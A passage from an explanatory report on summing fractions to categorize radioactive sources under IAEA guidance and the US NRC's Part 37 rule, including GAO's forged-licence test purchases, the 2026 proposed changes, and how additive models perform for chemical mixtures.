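Neither reaches 1, so for this pair the IAEA's single sum gives about twice the ratio for either scenario alone. The IAEA's approach is simpler and more cautious than the Seveso directive's separate sums, and it may be more accurate if the same person is exposed in both ways. The problem does not arise for sources of a single radionuclide, like the twelve in the storeroom.

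### Categories assigned by type of use

The ratio is only a starting point for categorizing a single source. The IAEA recommends a category for each of many common uses, and that category may be higher or lower than the one the ratio gives.

One example is the radioisotope thermoelectric generator, which turns the heat of radioactive decay into electricity. A typical strontium-90 generator has a ratio of about 740, which would put it in Category 2. But the IAEA places all such generators in Category 1 because they may contain large amounts of strontium or plutonium and often stand unsupervised in remote places. Industrial radiographers sometimes use ytterbium-169 to take images of welds and metal parts. A typical source has a ratio of 0.62, in the range for Category 4, but the IAEA assigns it to Category 2 because industrial radiography has had relatively many accidental exposures.

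The adjustment can also place a source in a less dangerous category than its ratio alone would. The americium-beryllium sources that drillers lower into wells typically have a ratio of about 12, but the IAEA recommends Category 3 because well-logging sources vary widely in activity and it prefers to keep each use within one category where practicable.

The caesium sources in the storeroom are in Category 4 only if the regulator categorizes them by activity alone. If they were level gauges, which measure how full a tank is, the IAEA would recommend Category 3 for each. Combining them would then raise the category by one instead of two.

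For a set of sources, the IAEA suggests that regulators may use A/D alone, which can put the set in a less strict category than its members. For example, three typical ytterbium sources have a combined ratio of 3 × 0.62 = 1.86, which corresponds to Category 3, although each source is in Category 2 because of its use. The IAEA has no explicit rule against this, but it advises regulators to consider other factors when they categorise a set. A sensible regulator would never put a set in a less strict category than its most strictly controlled member, because it would make little sense to relax the controls when there are more sources.

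### When sources count as close together

RS-G-1.9 applies the sum to sources in "close proximity", such as those in the same room or building during manufacturing, or in the same enclosure in storage. The IAEA specifies no distance and does not explain how to treat sources in adjoining rooms.

The choice of boundary can decide the category. If the twelve caesium sources are in separate locked rooms of one building, a regulator who counts by room has twelve Category 4 sources, while one who counts by building has a Category 2 set. Neither choice clearly contradicts the guide, and the regulator may also decide not to add the sources together.

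The best boundary probably depends on what the regulator is worried about. A fire could spread through a whole building, while a thief in a hurry might get into only one room. US security rules use a more definite test, based on whether someone could reach all the sources by getting past a single physical barrier. The IAEA notes that grouping sources during manufacture may have different safety implications from grouping them in use. Twelve gauges bolted to twelve tanks, for instance, would be harder to steal than twelve kept in one cupboard.

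The categories do not apply to packages in transport, which are covered by separate IAEA regulations. If a company sends its sources out to customers every morning and brings them back at night, its storeroom could therefore be in Category 2 overnight and empty during the day. The guide leaves regulators to decide whether the security requirements should follow the daily total or the largest amount the room ever holds. The second option is easier to enforce and resembles the Seveso rule of counting the largest quantity likely to be present.

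### What the combined category changes

In RS-G-1.9, the IAEA recommends that regulators use the categories to decide how strict licensing and inspections should be, which security measures to require and how to prepare for emergencies. The categories can also help regulators choose which sources need warning labels and which lost sources to look for first. The IAEA does not set a fixed list of locks, alarms and guards for each category in the guide.

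The IAEA's Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources recommends that every country keep a national register of at least its Category 1 and 2 sources. Regulators may also include Category 3 sources, since these can cause severe injuries, and the IAEA asks them to consider whether Categories 4 and 5 need to be included.

For exports of Category 1 and 2 sources, the code recommends that the exporting country notify the importing country in advance and, where appropriate, obtain its consent. The importing country should allow the shipment only if the recipient has permission to hold the source and the country can manage it safely and securely.

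If the regulator combines the twelve caesium sources, it can require Category 2 security for the storeroom. It is less clear whether all twelve should go on the register, because the IAEA describes the combined category as specific to the situation and the code refers to individual sources. A source that leaves the storeroom by itself is in Category 4 again, so an owner could export the sources one at a time without the notice that the code recommends for Category 2.

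The code and the guide are recommendations, so a combined ratio of 10.8 has legal consequences only where a country has written the rule into its own law or licences.

### What the ratio leaves out

An explosion that scatters a radioactive source may do most of its damage by making land and buildings unusable. The IAEA considers it very unlikely that a scattered Category 2 source would kill or permanently injure people nearby, and it expects little or no immediate risk to health beyond about a hundred metres. But the contaminated area, which could approach a square kilometre, would need cleaning up. For a large Category 1 source, the area could be a square kilometre or more.

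In an earlier document about the system's aims, the IAEA wrote that "consideration may also need to be given to the potential for contamination." In RS-G-1.9, the agency left out the social and economic consequences of accidents and attacks because nobody had developed a way to measure and compare them, especially between countries. It also left out clean-up costs because they vary by country and it wanted one ranking that every country could use.

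These are good reasons for leaving economic damage out of an international ranking, but they do not show that the damage would be small. The twelve caesium sources contain 1.08 TBq, about 5% of the 20 TBq that the IAEA considers dangerous once dispersed. Blowing them up would probably not cause severe radiation injuries, but the owners of the surrounding buildings could still face a large bill. The Category 2 rating reflects the danger of being near the intact sources and gives little indication of the cleanup cost.

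Two sets with the same ratio can also differ in how long they would contaminate an area. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, whereas iridium-192, common in industrial radiography, has a half-life of about 74 days. After two years, almost all the iridium would have decayed, but more than 95% of the caesium would remain. The IAEA's guide has no separate sum for contamination, but a country that is mainly worried about it could calculate one, with thresholds based on its own clean-up costs. The Seveso directive similarly has a separate sum for environmental hazards.

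The ratio also leaves out cancer risk, which the IAEA did not quantify when setting the D values, partly because early injuries would probably overshadow it in the short term. The IAEA adds that sources in higher categories will generally carry a higher cancer risk. This is reasonable for one person near an intact source, but less so if scattered material gives a small dose to thousands of people, none of whom would have early injuries. For large amounts of plutonium, the IAEA warns regulators to consider criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the ratio does not measure.

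### Revisions and national adoption

The five-category system dates from a 2003 IAEA report, which revised an earlier one, and RS-G-1.9 followed in 2005. As of December 2025, the German nuclear safety organisation GRS did not list a revision of RS-G-1.9 among the IAEA standards under development (*In Entwicklung befindliche Safety Standards*, 2025). The guide's examples still reflect the sources in use in 2004.

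The standard's age alone may not lead to a revision, because the IAEA (2025) wants such decisions to depend on a review of the standard, the safety significance of the proposed changes and the pace of developments. However, the IAEA is revising related documents, including its 2011 security recommendations for radioactive material. Its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024) sets out the plan for revising those recommendations. New recommendations could change how countries protect a Category 2 storeroom even if the method of calculating its category stays the same.

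Governments have adopted parts of the system. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) has its own table of the activities at which a sealed source counts as high-activity, but it uses the IAEA's D values for radionuclides missing from the table. *Categorization of Generators and other Radiation Sources* (2025), from Jamaica's Ministry of Industry, Investment and Commerce, bases its categories on RS-G-1.9 and repeats much of the IAEA's wording. Its descriptions of Categories 4 and 5 include a warning about delayed health effects, whereas the IAEA mentions only in a footnote that its own descriptions ignore them.

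## The US rule on aggregated radioactive material

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued Part 37 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations in 2013 to prevent the theft of dangerous amounts of radioactive material. The rule applies to hospitals, companies, universities and others licensed to hold such material. If a licensee keeps several small sources in one place and they add up to a Category 2 quantity, it must guard them as it would guard one large source.

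The NRC shares this work with 40 "agreement states", which license and inspect users within their borders under compatible rules. Together, the NRC and these states oversee about 80,000 Category 1 and 2 quantities of material, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026).

### The 16 materials and their thresholds

Part 37 lists 14 single radionuclides and two combinations of a radionuclide with beryllium. Each has a Category 2 threshold, shown below, and a Category 1 threshold exactly a hundred times as high.

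| Category 2 threshold (TBq) | Materials |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Californium-252 |
| 0.3 | Cobalt-60 |
| 0.4 | Radium-226 |
| 0.5 | Curium-244 |
| 0.6 | Americium-241, americium-241/beryllium, plutonium-238, plutonium-239/beryllium |
| 0.8 | Iridium-192 |
| 1 | Caesium-137 |
| 2 | Selenium-75 |
| 3 | Ytterbium-169 |
| 10 | Gadolinium-153, strontium-90 |
| 200 | Thulium-170 |
| 400 | Promethium-147 |

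The two thresholds are 10 and 1,000 times the IAEA's D value for each material. The NRC (2013) took them from the IAEA's Code of Conduct. It had also worked with the Department of Energy to identify which materials used in the US would attract terrorists, and in what amounts. The results closely matched the Category 2 thresholds. This is somewhat reassuring because the IAEA had started from the injuries a material could cause, while the American review considered how useful it would be to an attacker.

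The NRC includes sealed sources, material inside devices and loose material in the sum of fractions. Each Category 1 threshold is a hundred times the Category 2 threshold, so in practice a single sum using the Category 2 thresholds is enough. A total of at least 1 but less than 100 is a Category 2 quantity, and a total of 100 or more is a Category 1 quantity. The storeroom with twelve caesium sources of 0.09 TBq each has a total of 1.08, so a US licensee would have to give it Category 2 protection.

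Part 37 does not add up sources for the lower categories. If a hundred sources are each in Category 4 on the IAEA's scale but together reach Category 3, the licensee has no new duties under the rule. Materials that are not on the list also count as zero, however many of them a licensee holds. In 2010 a federal task force identified seven more radionuclides that might be a concern when aggregated, but did not recommend extra protection for them. The sum also excludes nuclear fuel, because other regulations cover it.

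### The single-barrier test

The sum has legal force only if the material is aggregated. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material* (2013) defines material as aggregated when it is "accessible by the breach of a single physical barrier" and the total reaches Category 2. The NRC's *Implementation Guidance for 10 CFR Part 37* defines a barrier as any structure that can isolate the material, such as a locked door.

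Suppose a company has 0.5 TBq of iridium-192 and 0.4 TBq of caesium-137. Neither reaches its own threshold, but the sum is

0.5/0.8 + 0.4/1 = 0.625 + 0.4 = 1.025

If both sources are in one room, a thief who breaks the lock gets a Category 2 quantity, and Part 37 applies. If each source is in its own locked room, the thief must break two locks to get both. The company then has 0.625 in one place and 0.4 in another, and Part 37 applies to neither. The company must still secure each source against unauthorised removal under the ordinary safety rules, but its locks do not have to meet Part 37's stricter standard.

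The barriers have to separate the sources from each other. A literal reading of the definition might let a company avoid Part 37 by putting both sources behind the same two doors, one after the other, since breaching one door would not give access to either source. The NRC evidently does not intend this, because Part 37 requires two independent controls for some of the material it covers.

The total also falls as the sources decay. In this example, the iridium-192 would drop below 0.48 TBq in less than five days, bringing the total below 1. The rule would apply again as soon as the company bought a fresh source. Since a licensee must have its background checks in place before it aggregates a Category 2 quantity, a company that regularly replaces its iridium would probably find it easier to comply all the time.

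In its guidance, the NRC tells licensees to start with everything they hold on the site. In one example, a licensee has 3 TBq of strontium-90, 0.5 TBq of caesium-137 and 0.1 TBq of americium-241. The fractions of the threshold quantities add up to 0.97, so the licensee is outside Part 37 wherever it keeps the material. If the site total is 1 or more, the licensee has to examine the barriers.

Another example involves 5 TBq of loose cobalt-60, almost 17 times the threshold of 0.3 TBq. The NRC accepts that Part 37 would not apply if the licensee divided the cobalt among several locations, each below the threshold and with barriers between them. That would take at least 17 locations. Allowing this makes sense if the aim is to limit what a thief can take in one break-in, although someone with enough time could break into several rooms.

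The test makes less sense for thefts by employees, because it counts barriers but not how many people can open them. One technician might have the keys to all 17 locations, and Part 37 would not require a background check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes an insider theft in *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). In April 2019 police arrested a technician in Arizona who had stolen three iridium devices from his workplace. According to a court filing, he intended to release the material at a shopping mall.

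The test is also a poor measure of the risk from fire or sabotage. A fire could spread through both of the company's locked rooms, and a saboteur with explosives would not need to open either one. The NRC designed Part 37 to prevent theft and diversion (moving material to an unauthorised place, possibly on the same site), and it treats any protection against sabotage as a side benefit.

### What a licensee has to do

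A licensee with an aggregated Category 2 quantity must:

- investigate the background of anyone who needs to reach the material alone, with fingerprints and an FBI criminal record check, and repeat this every ten years
- keep the material in a security zone where everyone else has an escort
- monitor the zone continuously, and be able to assess and respond to a break-in
- check at least once a week that the material is still there
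- write a security plan, train the people who carry it out every year, and maintain and test the alarms
- coordinate with the local police at least once a year
- confirm with the regulator, before transferring a Category 2 quantity, that the recipient may have it.

The licensee names a "reviewing official" to decide whom it can trust. This official also needs a background check and cannot appoint other reviewing officials. The NRC allows escorts to watch visitors by camera as long as they can respond immediately.

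A licensee with a Category 1 quantity has further duties. It must be able to immediately detect any attempt to remove the material, so a weekly check is not enough. It must also notify the authorities before a shipment and track the vehicle's position. For a Category 2 shipment, the licensee must keep the material under constant control or surveillance, and someone must start an investigation if the shipment is more than six hours late.

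The National Source Tracking System, an important control, covers a source only if it is in Category 1 or 2 by itself, regardless of the sum. The system records when a licensee makes, sells, receives or disposes of such a source. The twelve caesium sources would need a security zone, but none of them would appear in the tracking system.

Part 37 has lighter rules for some radioactive waste. A licensee with a Category 2 quantity of bulky waste mainly needs continuous barriers, a locked entrance with a monitored alarm, and a plan to call armed police. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, these lighter rules don't apply to waste that weighs less than 2,000 kilograms and contains separate sources, certain filter resins or activated material (material that has become radioactive through exposure to radiation). The weight limit presumably exists because heavy waste is hard to steal.

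### Drums, devices, distance and vehicles

Licensees have an interest in finding extra barriers, because enough of them would put a store outside Part 37. The NRC's guidance, last revised in March 2022, covers several unclear cases. In most of them, the answer depends on how a thief could remove the material.

Suppose a storeroom contains three locked drums, each holding 0.4 of the Category 2 threshold. If the locked lids count as barriers, the licensee has three separate quantities of 0.4. If they don't, it has a total of 1.2 times the threshold and must comply with Part 37. The NRC counts a drum as a barrier only if nobody could readily open or move it, for example because the licensee has locked the lid and bolted the drum to the floor. Otherwise a thief could roll the drum out and open it elsewhere. For loose drums, the barrier is the room or fence around them, and the licensee adds their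 contents together.

A portable device never counts as a barrier, even if it holds its source inside heavy shielding, because a thief who takes the device also takes the source. If an industrial radiographer keeps several such devices in one locked cage and their total reaches Category 2, they are aggregated. Part 37 then requires a second independent control, such as another lock, whenever nobody is watching them.

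Distance can count as a barrier on a large site, but the NRC has declined to set a minimum. The licensee has to show that the distance would delay a thief, and the NRC suggests comparing this delay with that from a lock and chain or a lockable cage. The delay depends on factors such as how easily someone could move the devices, what tools and vehicles are available, and how long it takes to travel between the devices. It also helps if the devices are part of the plant's operations, because staff would quickly notice if one stopped working. Twelve gauges bolted to twelve widely spaced tanks might therefore count separately. If workers removed the sources for maintenance and stored them in one room, the licensee would have to add them together.

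This leaves licensees to judge their own boundaries, as the EPA does when it lets owners decide which vessels could be involved in the same accident. The NRC puts the burden of proof on licensees, can inspect their analysis, and advises them to consult their regulator before relying on distance. A fixed minimum distance would be easier to enforce, but even half a mile gives little protection if a thief can drive from one device to the next.

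For vehicles, the NRC ignores inner barriers because someone who steals a truck gets everything on it. The iridium and caesium from the earlier example therefore add up to 1.025 even if each is in its own locked box. A company that stays outside Part 37 by keeping them in separate rooms has to follow the transport rules when it puts them on the same truck, though it could avoid those rules by using two trucks.

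### From security orders to a rule

Before the September 2001 attacks, the NRC's rules mainly aimed to prevent accidental exposure. Afterwards, it studied how terrorists might obtain radioactive material and began sending security orders to licensees. The first orders, in June 2003, went to a few very large users, operators of irradiators (machines that sterilise goods with radiation) holding more than 370 TBq. Manufacturers and distributors followed in January 2004. In November 2005, the NRC extended the controls to other licensees with Category 1 or 2 quantities, including companies whose sources might reach those quantities only when combined.

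In 2005, Congress gave the NRC the power to require fingerprints more widely, and further orders followed in 2006 and 2007. Only licensees with aggregated quantities at or above the Category 2 threshold had to carry out the orders, so aggregation was in use before Part 37. The NRC replaced the orders with a rule because each new licensee would have needed a separate order and because the public had no chance to comment on the orders. Nearly 1,400 licensees were already following the orders when the NRC published the rule in March 2013. Licensees had a year to comply, and the agreement states had three years to adopt compatible requirements.

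Christine Gregoire, the governor of Washington State, thought the controls were not strict enough. She had petitioned the NRC to require satellite tracking for vehicles carrying highly radioactive portable devices. Failing that, she wanted states to be free to set stricter rules. She argued that tracking was fairly cheap and would help the police find a missing source, though she accepted that it would not guarantee that they found it.

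The NRC rejected both requests. It required position tracking only for Category 1 shipments. It also required the states' transport rules to be essentially identical to its own, because shipments cross state borders. For Category 2, it relied on constant surveillance and on disabling parked vehicles. A truck could therefore carry 99 times the Category 2 threshold without a tracking device if the driver met the other requirements.

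Others object that the rule is too strict. The NRC's guidance gives the example of a mobile radiographer with 60-curie iridium sources who considers them low-risk because they would be hard to make into a weapon. Sixty curies is about 2.2 TBq, so each source is 2.8 times the Category 2 threshold. The NRC replies that the federal task force has repeatedly reviewed the thresholds and found them appropriate. That supports the list as a whole, but it does not answer the radiographer's point that some materials are easier to misuse than others with the same A/D.

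The NRC had also commissioned an outside panel to examine a weakness that a storage rule could not fix, an apparent "good faith presumption" in its licensing that had justified only minimal investigation of new applicants.

### GAO's test purchases

GAO has repeatedly tested whether someone with bad intentions could buy radioactive material. For *Nuclear Security* (2016), its investigators set up three fictitious companies with empty premises and applied for licences to hold a Category 3 source just below the Category 2 threshold. Officials visited all three companies, and two applications failed because the officials asked searching questions. In the third case, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and the company got its licence.

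GAO used an altered version of that licence to obtain commitments from sellers to supply several Category 3 quantities that together reached Category 2, a total that should have brought much stricter controls. It had done something similar in 2007. In 2016, the NRC's checks stopped two of the three companies, but a single failure was enough for the third to secure the commitments.

GAO tried again for its 2022 report, using forged licences. Its investigators bought a Category 3 quantity from each of two American vendors, who shipped the material. The investigators refused both deliveries at the last moment so that the shippers and vendors never lost control of it. GAO concludes that someone might be able to reach Category 2 by buying from several vendors. That seems right, because two quantities of just over half the Category 2 threshold would be enough. GAO does not say that its own two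 purchases added up to Category 2.

GAO also tried to buy from a foreign vendor, which contacted a state regulator to check the licence. The regulator recognised the forgery, which two other vendors had accepted, and told the FBI, and GAO gave up the purchase. American rules did not require this vendor to check, and doing so was against its financial interest. The case shows that contacting the regulator can expose a forged licence, but a single case cannot show how reliable such checks would be.

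Part 37 offers little protection against purchases spread over several sellers. It relies on the licensee to add up its own holdings, and someone with a forged licence has no reason to do so. A seller transferring a Category 2 quantity must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or through the NRC's online License Verification System, but for a Category 3 quantity a copy of the licence is enough. Each seller knows only about its own sale, so nobody can tell that a buyer has accumulated 0.6 of the threshold from one seller and 0.5 from another.

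The NRC confirms in its *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* that its tracking system would not have identified the purchases, because the sources were in Category 3. It emphasises that GAO did not try to buy Category 1 or 2 sources, which are subject to stricter checks. GAO says it did not try because of those stricter checks.

NRC officials told GAO that they could order vendors to telephone a regulator before every Category 3 sale, but did not see enough basis to do so immediately. They considered an emergency order unjustified because Category 3 quantities would limit the consequences of a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. In a letter to GAO, the NRC (2023) said it had warned sellers about forged licences, reminded them that they could contact the regulator, and sped up work on a rule that would require them to do so.

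The disagreement is partly about which harms to count. The NRC considers early deaths and severe radiation injuries, and GAO wants it to consider evacuation, clean-up and lost business as well. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) cites a 2019 accident at a University of Washington building in Seattle, in which contractors breached a caesium source and released about 1.25 curies. That amount is under 5% of the Category 2 threshold and falls in Category 4. The accident cost an estimated $156 million, and the building stayed closed until April 2021.

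GAO also cites estimates by Sandia National Laboratories that a dirty bomb with a Category 1 or a Category 3 quantity could cause $24 billion to $30 billion in losses. If these estimates are right, they weaken the case for adding sources together and for the present threshold. A bomb made with a single Category 3 source could cause nearly as much in losses as one made with a much larger source, so it would matter less whether a buyer could accumulate enough to reach Category 2. It would be better to protect Category 3 sources individually.

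### The planned licence checks

The NRC had considered closer control of Category 3 sources long before GAO's 2022 test. In 2009 its staff recommended adding them to the tracking system, but the commissioners split two to two. In 2017 the staff advised against both tracking and compulsory licence checks because they judged that the risk did not justify the cost. The commissioners nevertheless decided in favour of the checks in December 2021, and *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2021) instructed the staff to start work on a rule.

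The staff finished a draft a year later. Sellers would have had to confirm a Category 3 buyer's licence through the online system or with the regulator no more than seven days before the transfer (Dorman, 2022, *Proposed Rule*). Applicants would also have had to show that they would use the material as stated, for example by installing equipment first. The staff estimated a net cost of about $23.1 million but recommended going ahead because of benefits they could not express in money.

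The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) shows that Chair Hanson and Commissioner Crowell approved the draft, while Commissioners Wright and Caputo approved some parts and rejected others. The fifth seat was vacant, and the main provisions did not win a majority. The NRC therefore dropped the plan and announced this on 2 April 2024 in *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024).

Crowell supported the draft in *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability Rulemaking*, arguing that it dealt with existing weaknesses, including those that GAO had found in 2016 and 2022. Caputo replied in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112* that the checks would burden more than 4,000 licensees without any measured gain in safety or security. She cited a 2017 staff assessment that the threat had not changed significantly since 1975, and a 2022 task force report that found no significant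 gaps beyond those already being addressed. She also noted that licensees had reported only one event involving a Category 3 source between January 2017 and February 2024. In her view, the rules were sound, and GAO had found isolated failures to apply them.

That last argument fits the 2016 test, in which an official did not examine an applicant closely enough. It fits the 2022 test less well, because the rules allowed vendors to rely on a copy of a licence. The shortage of reported events is better evidence, although seven years is too short a period to show much about the risk of a rare attack.

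The cost averages less than $5,800 per licensee. The checks would pay for themselves if they had about a one in a thousand chance of preventing a dirty bomb that would cause $24 billion in losses. It is uncertain whether they would come close to that, since an attacker might steal the material or use something else. Caputo did not do this calculation, and the NRC leaves out most such losses when it decides how much security to require.

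Even if the commissioners had approved them, the checks would not have added up a buyer's purchases. A regulator could have confirmed that a licence was genuine and covered the quantity in a particular sale, but would not necessarily have known what the buyer had already received from other sellers. Knowing this would require adding Category 3 sources to the tracking system, as GAO recommended in 2016. According to the 2024 GAO report, the NRC estimated that its most expensive tracking option would cost about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year, in 2023 prices.

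The NRC did act on another GAO recommendation. Since 2019 its guidance has required officials to visit all unknown applicants in person, including those who want a Category 3 source, and to ask about security. This should make it harder to get a real licence for a fictitious company, but it does nothing about forged licences. In June 2024, NRC staff told GAO that they had no further plans for the licence checks or for tracking. In response, GAO suggested that Congress require both.

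### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC published its proposal for Part 37 on 9 April 2026. The eight changes listed would reduce what a licensee has to do once its sum of fractions reaches 1. They leave the thresholds, the formula for the sum and the definition of "aggregated" unchanged, and they do not revive the Category 3 licence checks.

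Under the proposal, licensees would no longer have to check every week that a Category 2 quantity is still there. The NRC introduced these checks so that an insider could not take material and go unnoticed for long. It now argues that many Category 2 sources, such as radiography devices, are used daily, so workers would soon notice if one were missing. This is a good argument for devices in daily use, but it is weaker for spare sources in a storeroom that nobody may open for months, and the proposal would end the weekly check for both. The NRC adds that licensees must still detect unauthorised removal, but an alarm designed to catch intruders may not help against an employee who is allowed in.

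Refresher training and coordination with the police would each take place every three years instead of every year, with extra sessions after significant changes. The NRC considers annual police contact unnecessary if officers know the site and it hasn't changed. But police officers change jobs, and after three years some of those who respond to an alarm may never have heard of the storeroom. The NRC asked the public how often this coordination should take place.

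The proposal would also end the requirement to repeat background investigations every ten years. The NRC reports that no repeat investigation has led a licensee to withdraw anyone's access, but Part 37 is only 13 years old, so most people have probably had at most one repeat. Reviewing officials could still withdraw access if they learned something worrying, though they might be less likely to learn it without a scheduled check.

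The NRC would also remove or relax several smaller duties. Licensees would not need a separate programme for maintaining and testing alarms, or backup communications, because the NRC believes the general duty to detect and respond already covers both. They would still have to certify their reviewing officials under oath but would stop sending the certificates to the NRC. Drivers could disable a vehicle by taking the key, which the current rule does not accept as sufficient. The NRC reasons that most modern vehicles will not start without their own electronic key. The eighth change affects only wording.

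The public had until 11 May 2026 to comment. As of its September update, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which uses the NRC's schedule, listed 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. Until a final rule takes effect, licensees must still do the weekly checks and yearly training.

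## When adding fractions predicts harm

The summation rules of the Seveso directive, the IAEA and the NRC all assume that the hazards of separate items add up. Toxicologists have run more than a thousand experiments on chemical mixtures, and in most of them addition predicted the measured result to within a factor of two. Addition works much less well for fissile material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), because the danger from ten packages depends on how far apart they are and what lies between them. Companies that ship fissile material still add up a number for each package, but they have to work out how the packages affect each other before they can assign those numbers.

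### Two ways to predict a mixture's effect

Toxicologists mainly use two models, which Cedergreen (2014), in *Quantifying Synergy*, traces to papers from 1926 and 1939. The older model, concentration addition, treats the chemicals in a mixture as if they were stronger and weaker dilutions of one substance, all acting on the same target in the body. For two chemicals A and B, it predicts that the mixture will have a chosen effect when

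c_A/EC_A + c_B/EC_B = 1

Here c_A is the concentration of A in the mixture, and EC_A is the concentration at which A alone would have the chosen effect. This is a sum of fractions in which each denominator is a concentration measured in the laboratory instead of a legal threshold.

Suppose that chemical A kills half the water fleas in a tank at 10 micrograms per litre, and chemical B does so at 40. A tank with 4 micrograms of A and 24 of B per litre has a sum of

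4/10 + 24/40 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1

so half the fleas should die.

The other model, independent action, assumes that the chemicals act on different targets and that death from each is a separate chance event. Suppose the amount of A in a tank would alone kill 20% of the fleas and the amount of B would alone kill 30%. A flea then has a 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 chance of surviving both, so the mixture should kill 44%.

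The models differ most when a mixture contains many chemicals at low doses. If ten chemicals are each present at a tenth of the concentration that would kill half the fleas, their fractions add up to 1, so concentration addition predicts that half will die. Independent action is calculated from the percentage of fleas each chemical would kill on its own at that low dose. If each would kill 1%, the model predicts that the mixture will kill about 10%, and if each would kill none, it predicts no deaths.

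In safety rules, a chemical below its threshold is supposed to do no harm. If thresholds marked zero effect and independent action were correct, there would be no need to add up the chemicals in a mixture. But very small effects are hard to distinguish from zero. In the talk *Endocrine Disruption*, Kortenkamp calculates that a hundred independent chemicals, each producing 1% of the maximum effect, would together produce 63% of it. If each produced only 0.1%, the total would still be 9.5%.

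Regulators often rely on the "no observed effect concentration" (NOEC), the highest tested concentration at which the results do not differ significantly from those of an untreated group. A small or noisy experiment can easily miss an effect, which makes the NOEC too high. Kortenkamp gives the example of a cell growth test of o,p'-DDT, a form of the pesticide DDT. The curve fitted to the data showed an effect at the NOEC equal to 9% of the maximum.

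### Eight chemicals with no detectable effect

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, tested whether chemicals too dilute to have a detectable effect alone could have one together. They chose eight that weakly imitate oestrogen, including bisphenol A, used in plastics, and genistein, found in soya. They used yeast cells modified to respond when a chemical activates the human oestrogen receptor, and measured the strength of the response by how much light the sample absorbed.

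The researchers first tested each chemical alone at many concentrations and fitted a curve to the results. They used the curve to estimate the EC01, the concentration that would produce 1% of the maximum effect, because an effect that small cannot be measured directly. They then mixed all eight chemicals, each at half its EC01, so that none would dominate.

The mixture of eight chemicals had a clear effect that closely matched the prediction from concentration addition. Independent action predicted a much smaller effect, as did effect summation, which adds up the responses that the chemicals would produce separately.

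Adding doses can give a much larger answer than adding effects, as a simplified calculation shows. If the response rises with the square of the dose at low doses, half the EC01 produces about 0.25% of the maximum effect, and eight such effects add up to 2%. Concentration addition instead treats the mixture as a single chemical at 8 × 0.5 = 4 times its EC01. Four times the dose would give sixteen times the 1% response, or 16%, but the curve starts to level off, so the prediction is about 14%. These figures are not from the experiment, but Kortenkamp reports that many oestrogenic chemicals in this test have curves between a straight line and a square. With a straight line, the two methods would give almost the same answer.

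A researcher who expected the smaller figure would conclude that the chemicals had strengthened each other. Kortenkamp points out that the joint effect of the eight chemicals would have looked like an interaction if the team had used either of the other two methods. Whether a mixture counts as interacting therefore depends partly on the model used to predict its effect.

The same group also combined eleven weak chemicals with oestradiol, the main natural oestrogen, using 50,000 parts of the weak chemicals to one part of the hormone. Alone, each weak chemical had an effect too small to measure, but together they almost doubled the hormone's effect. Concentration addition predicted this result well too.

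Yeast cells are a very simple test. They all respond through one receptor, the situation concentration addition was designed for, and they lack the organs that absorb, break down and excrete chemicals in an animal. When an audience member raised this, Kortenkamp agreed that researchers could not apply the results to animals without repeating the experiments.

*Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial* (Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues, 2025) cites a later experiment on rats with a mixture of 15 pesticides and phthalates (chemicals that make plastics flexible). Each chemical was below the dose at which it had an observed harmful effect, yet the mixture caused malformations of the reproductive tract. The chemicals acted by different mechanisms, so low-dose effects do not seem to require a single shared target.

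### How often addition is wrong

Cedergreen reviewed experiments on pesticides, metals and antifoulants, which are chemicals that stop organisms growing on ships' hulls. She counted a mixture as synergistic, or stronger than expected, if it produced its effect at less than half the concentration predicted by concentration addition. The table covers mixtures of two chemicals.

| Type of chemical | Synergistic | Within a factor of two of the prediction |
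|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 7% | 88% |
| Metals | 3% | 86% |
| Antifoulants | 26% | 64% |

The figure for metals is imprecise because the review had only about 20 metal mixtures, so each one accounts for about 5% of the total. For all three groups, the error was rarely more than tenfold. Scientists often choose mixtures because they suspect an interaction, so interactions may be less common among randomly chosen pairs. But they usually test hardy laboratory species, which could hide some interactions.

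About 95% of the synergistic pesticide cases involved either azole fungicides or a group of insecticides that block an enzyme in the nervous system. Azoles block enzymes that many animals use to break down other chemicals, so an insecticide that an animal would normally clear can stay in its body and do more damage. A regulator can therefore add the fractions for most pesticides and treat azoles separately.

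Harm from antifoulants is harder to predict by adding fractions. Of 33 mixtures with three or four ingredients, 20 were synergistic. Most antifouling products contain more than one ingredient, so Cedergreen suggests that manufacturers are choosing ingredients that strengthen each other. Ingredients can also react before they reach an animal. Zinc pyrithione, for example, reacts with dissolved copper to form copper pyrithione, which is more toxic. A sum based on the original ingredients would leave out this new chemical unless someone had already tested the combination.

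Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2021), in *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures*, looked at a wider range of chemicals and effects. They found 1,220 mixture experiments published between 2007 and 2018. In 557 of these, the original researchers claimed a departure from additivity, and 388 gave enough data to recalculate the prediction.

Of those 388 mixtures, 65% were within a factor of two of what concentration addition predicts. Another 20% were stronger than this range, and 15% were weaker. Since the team rechecked only experiments that claimed an interaction, 20% is probably too high for mixtures in general. The 78 confirmed cases of synergy are about 6% of all 1,220 experiments, though some claims the team could not recheck may also have been right.

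A factor of two is a generous definition of agreement. Under a stricter standard that allowed errors of roughly 25%, only 19% of the 388 mixtures were additive. Concentration addition is therefore better for estimating the approximate size of an effect than its exact value. This imprecision matters less when a rule is used only to assign a tier.

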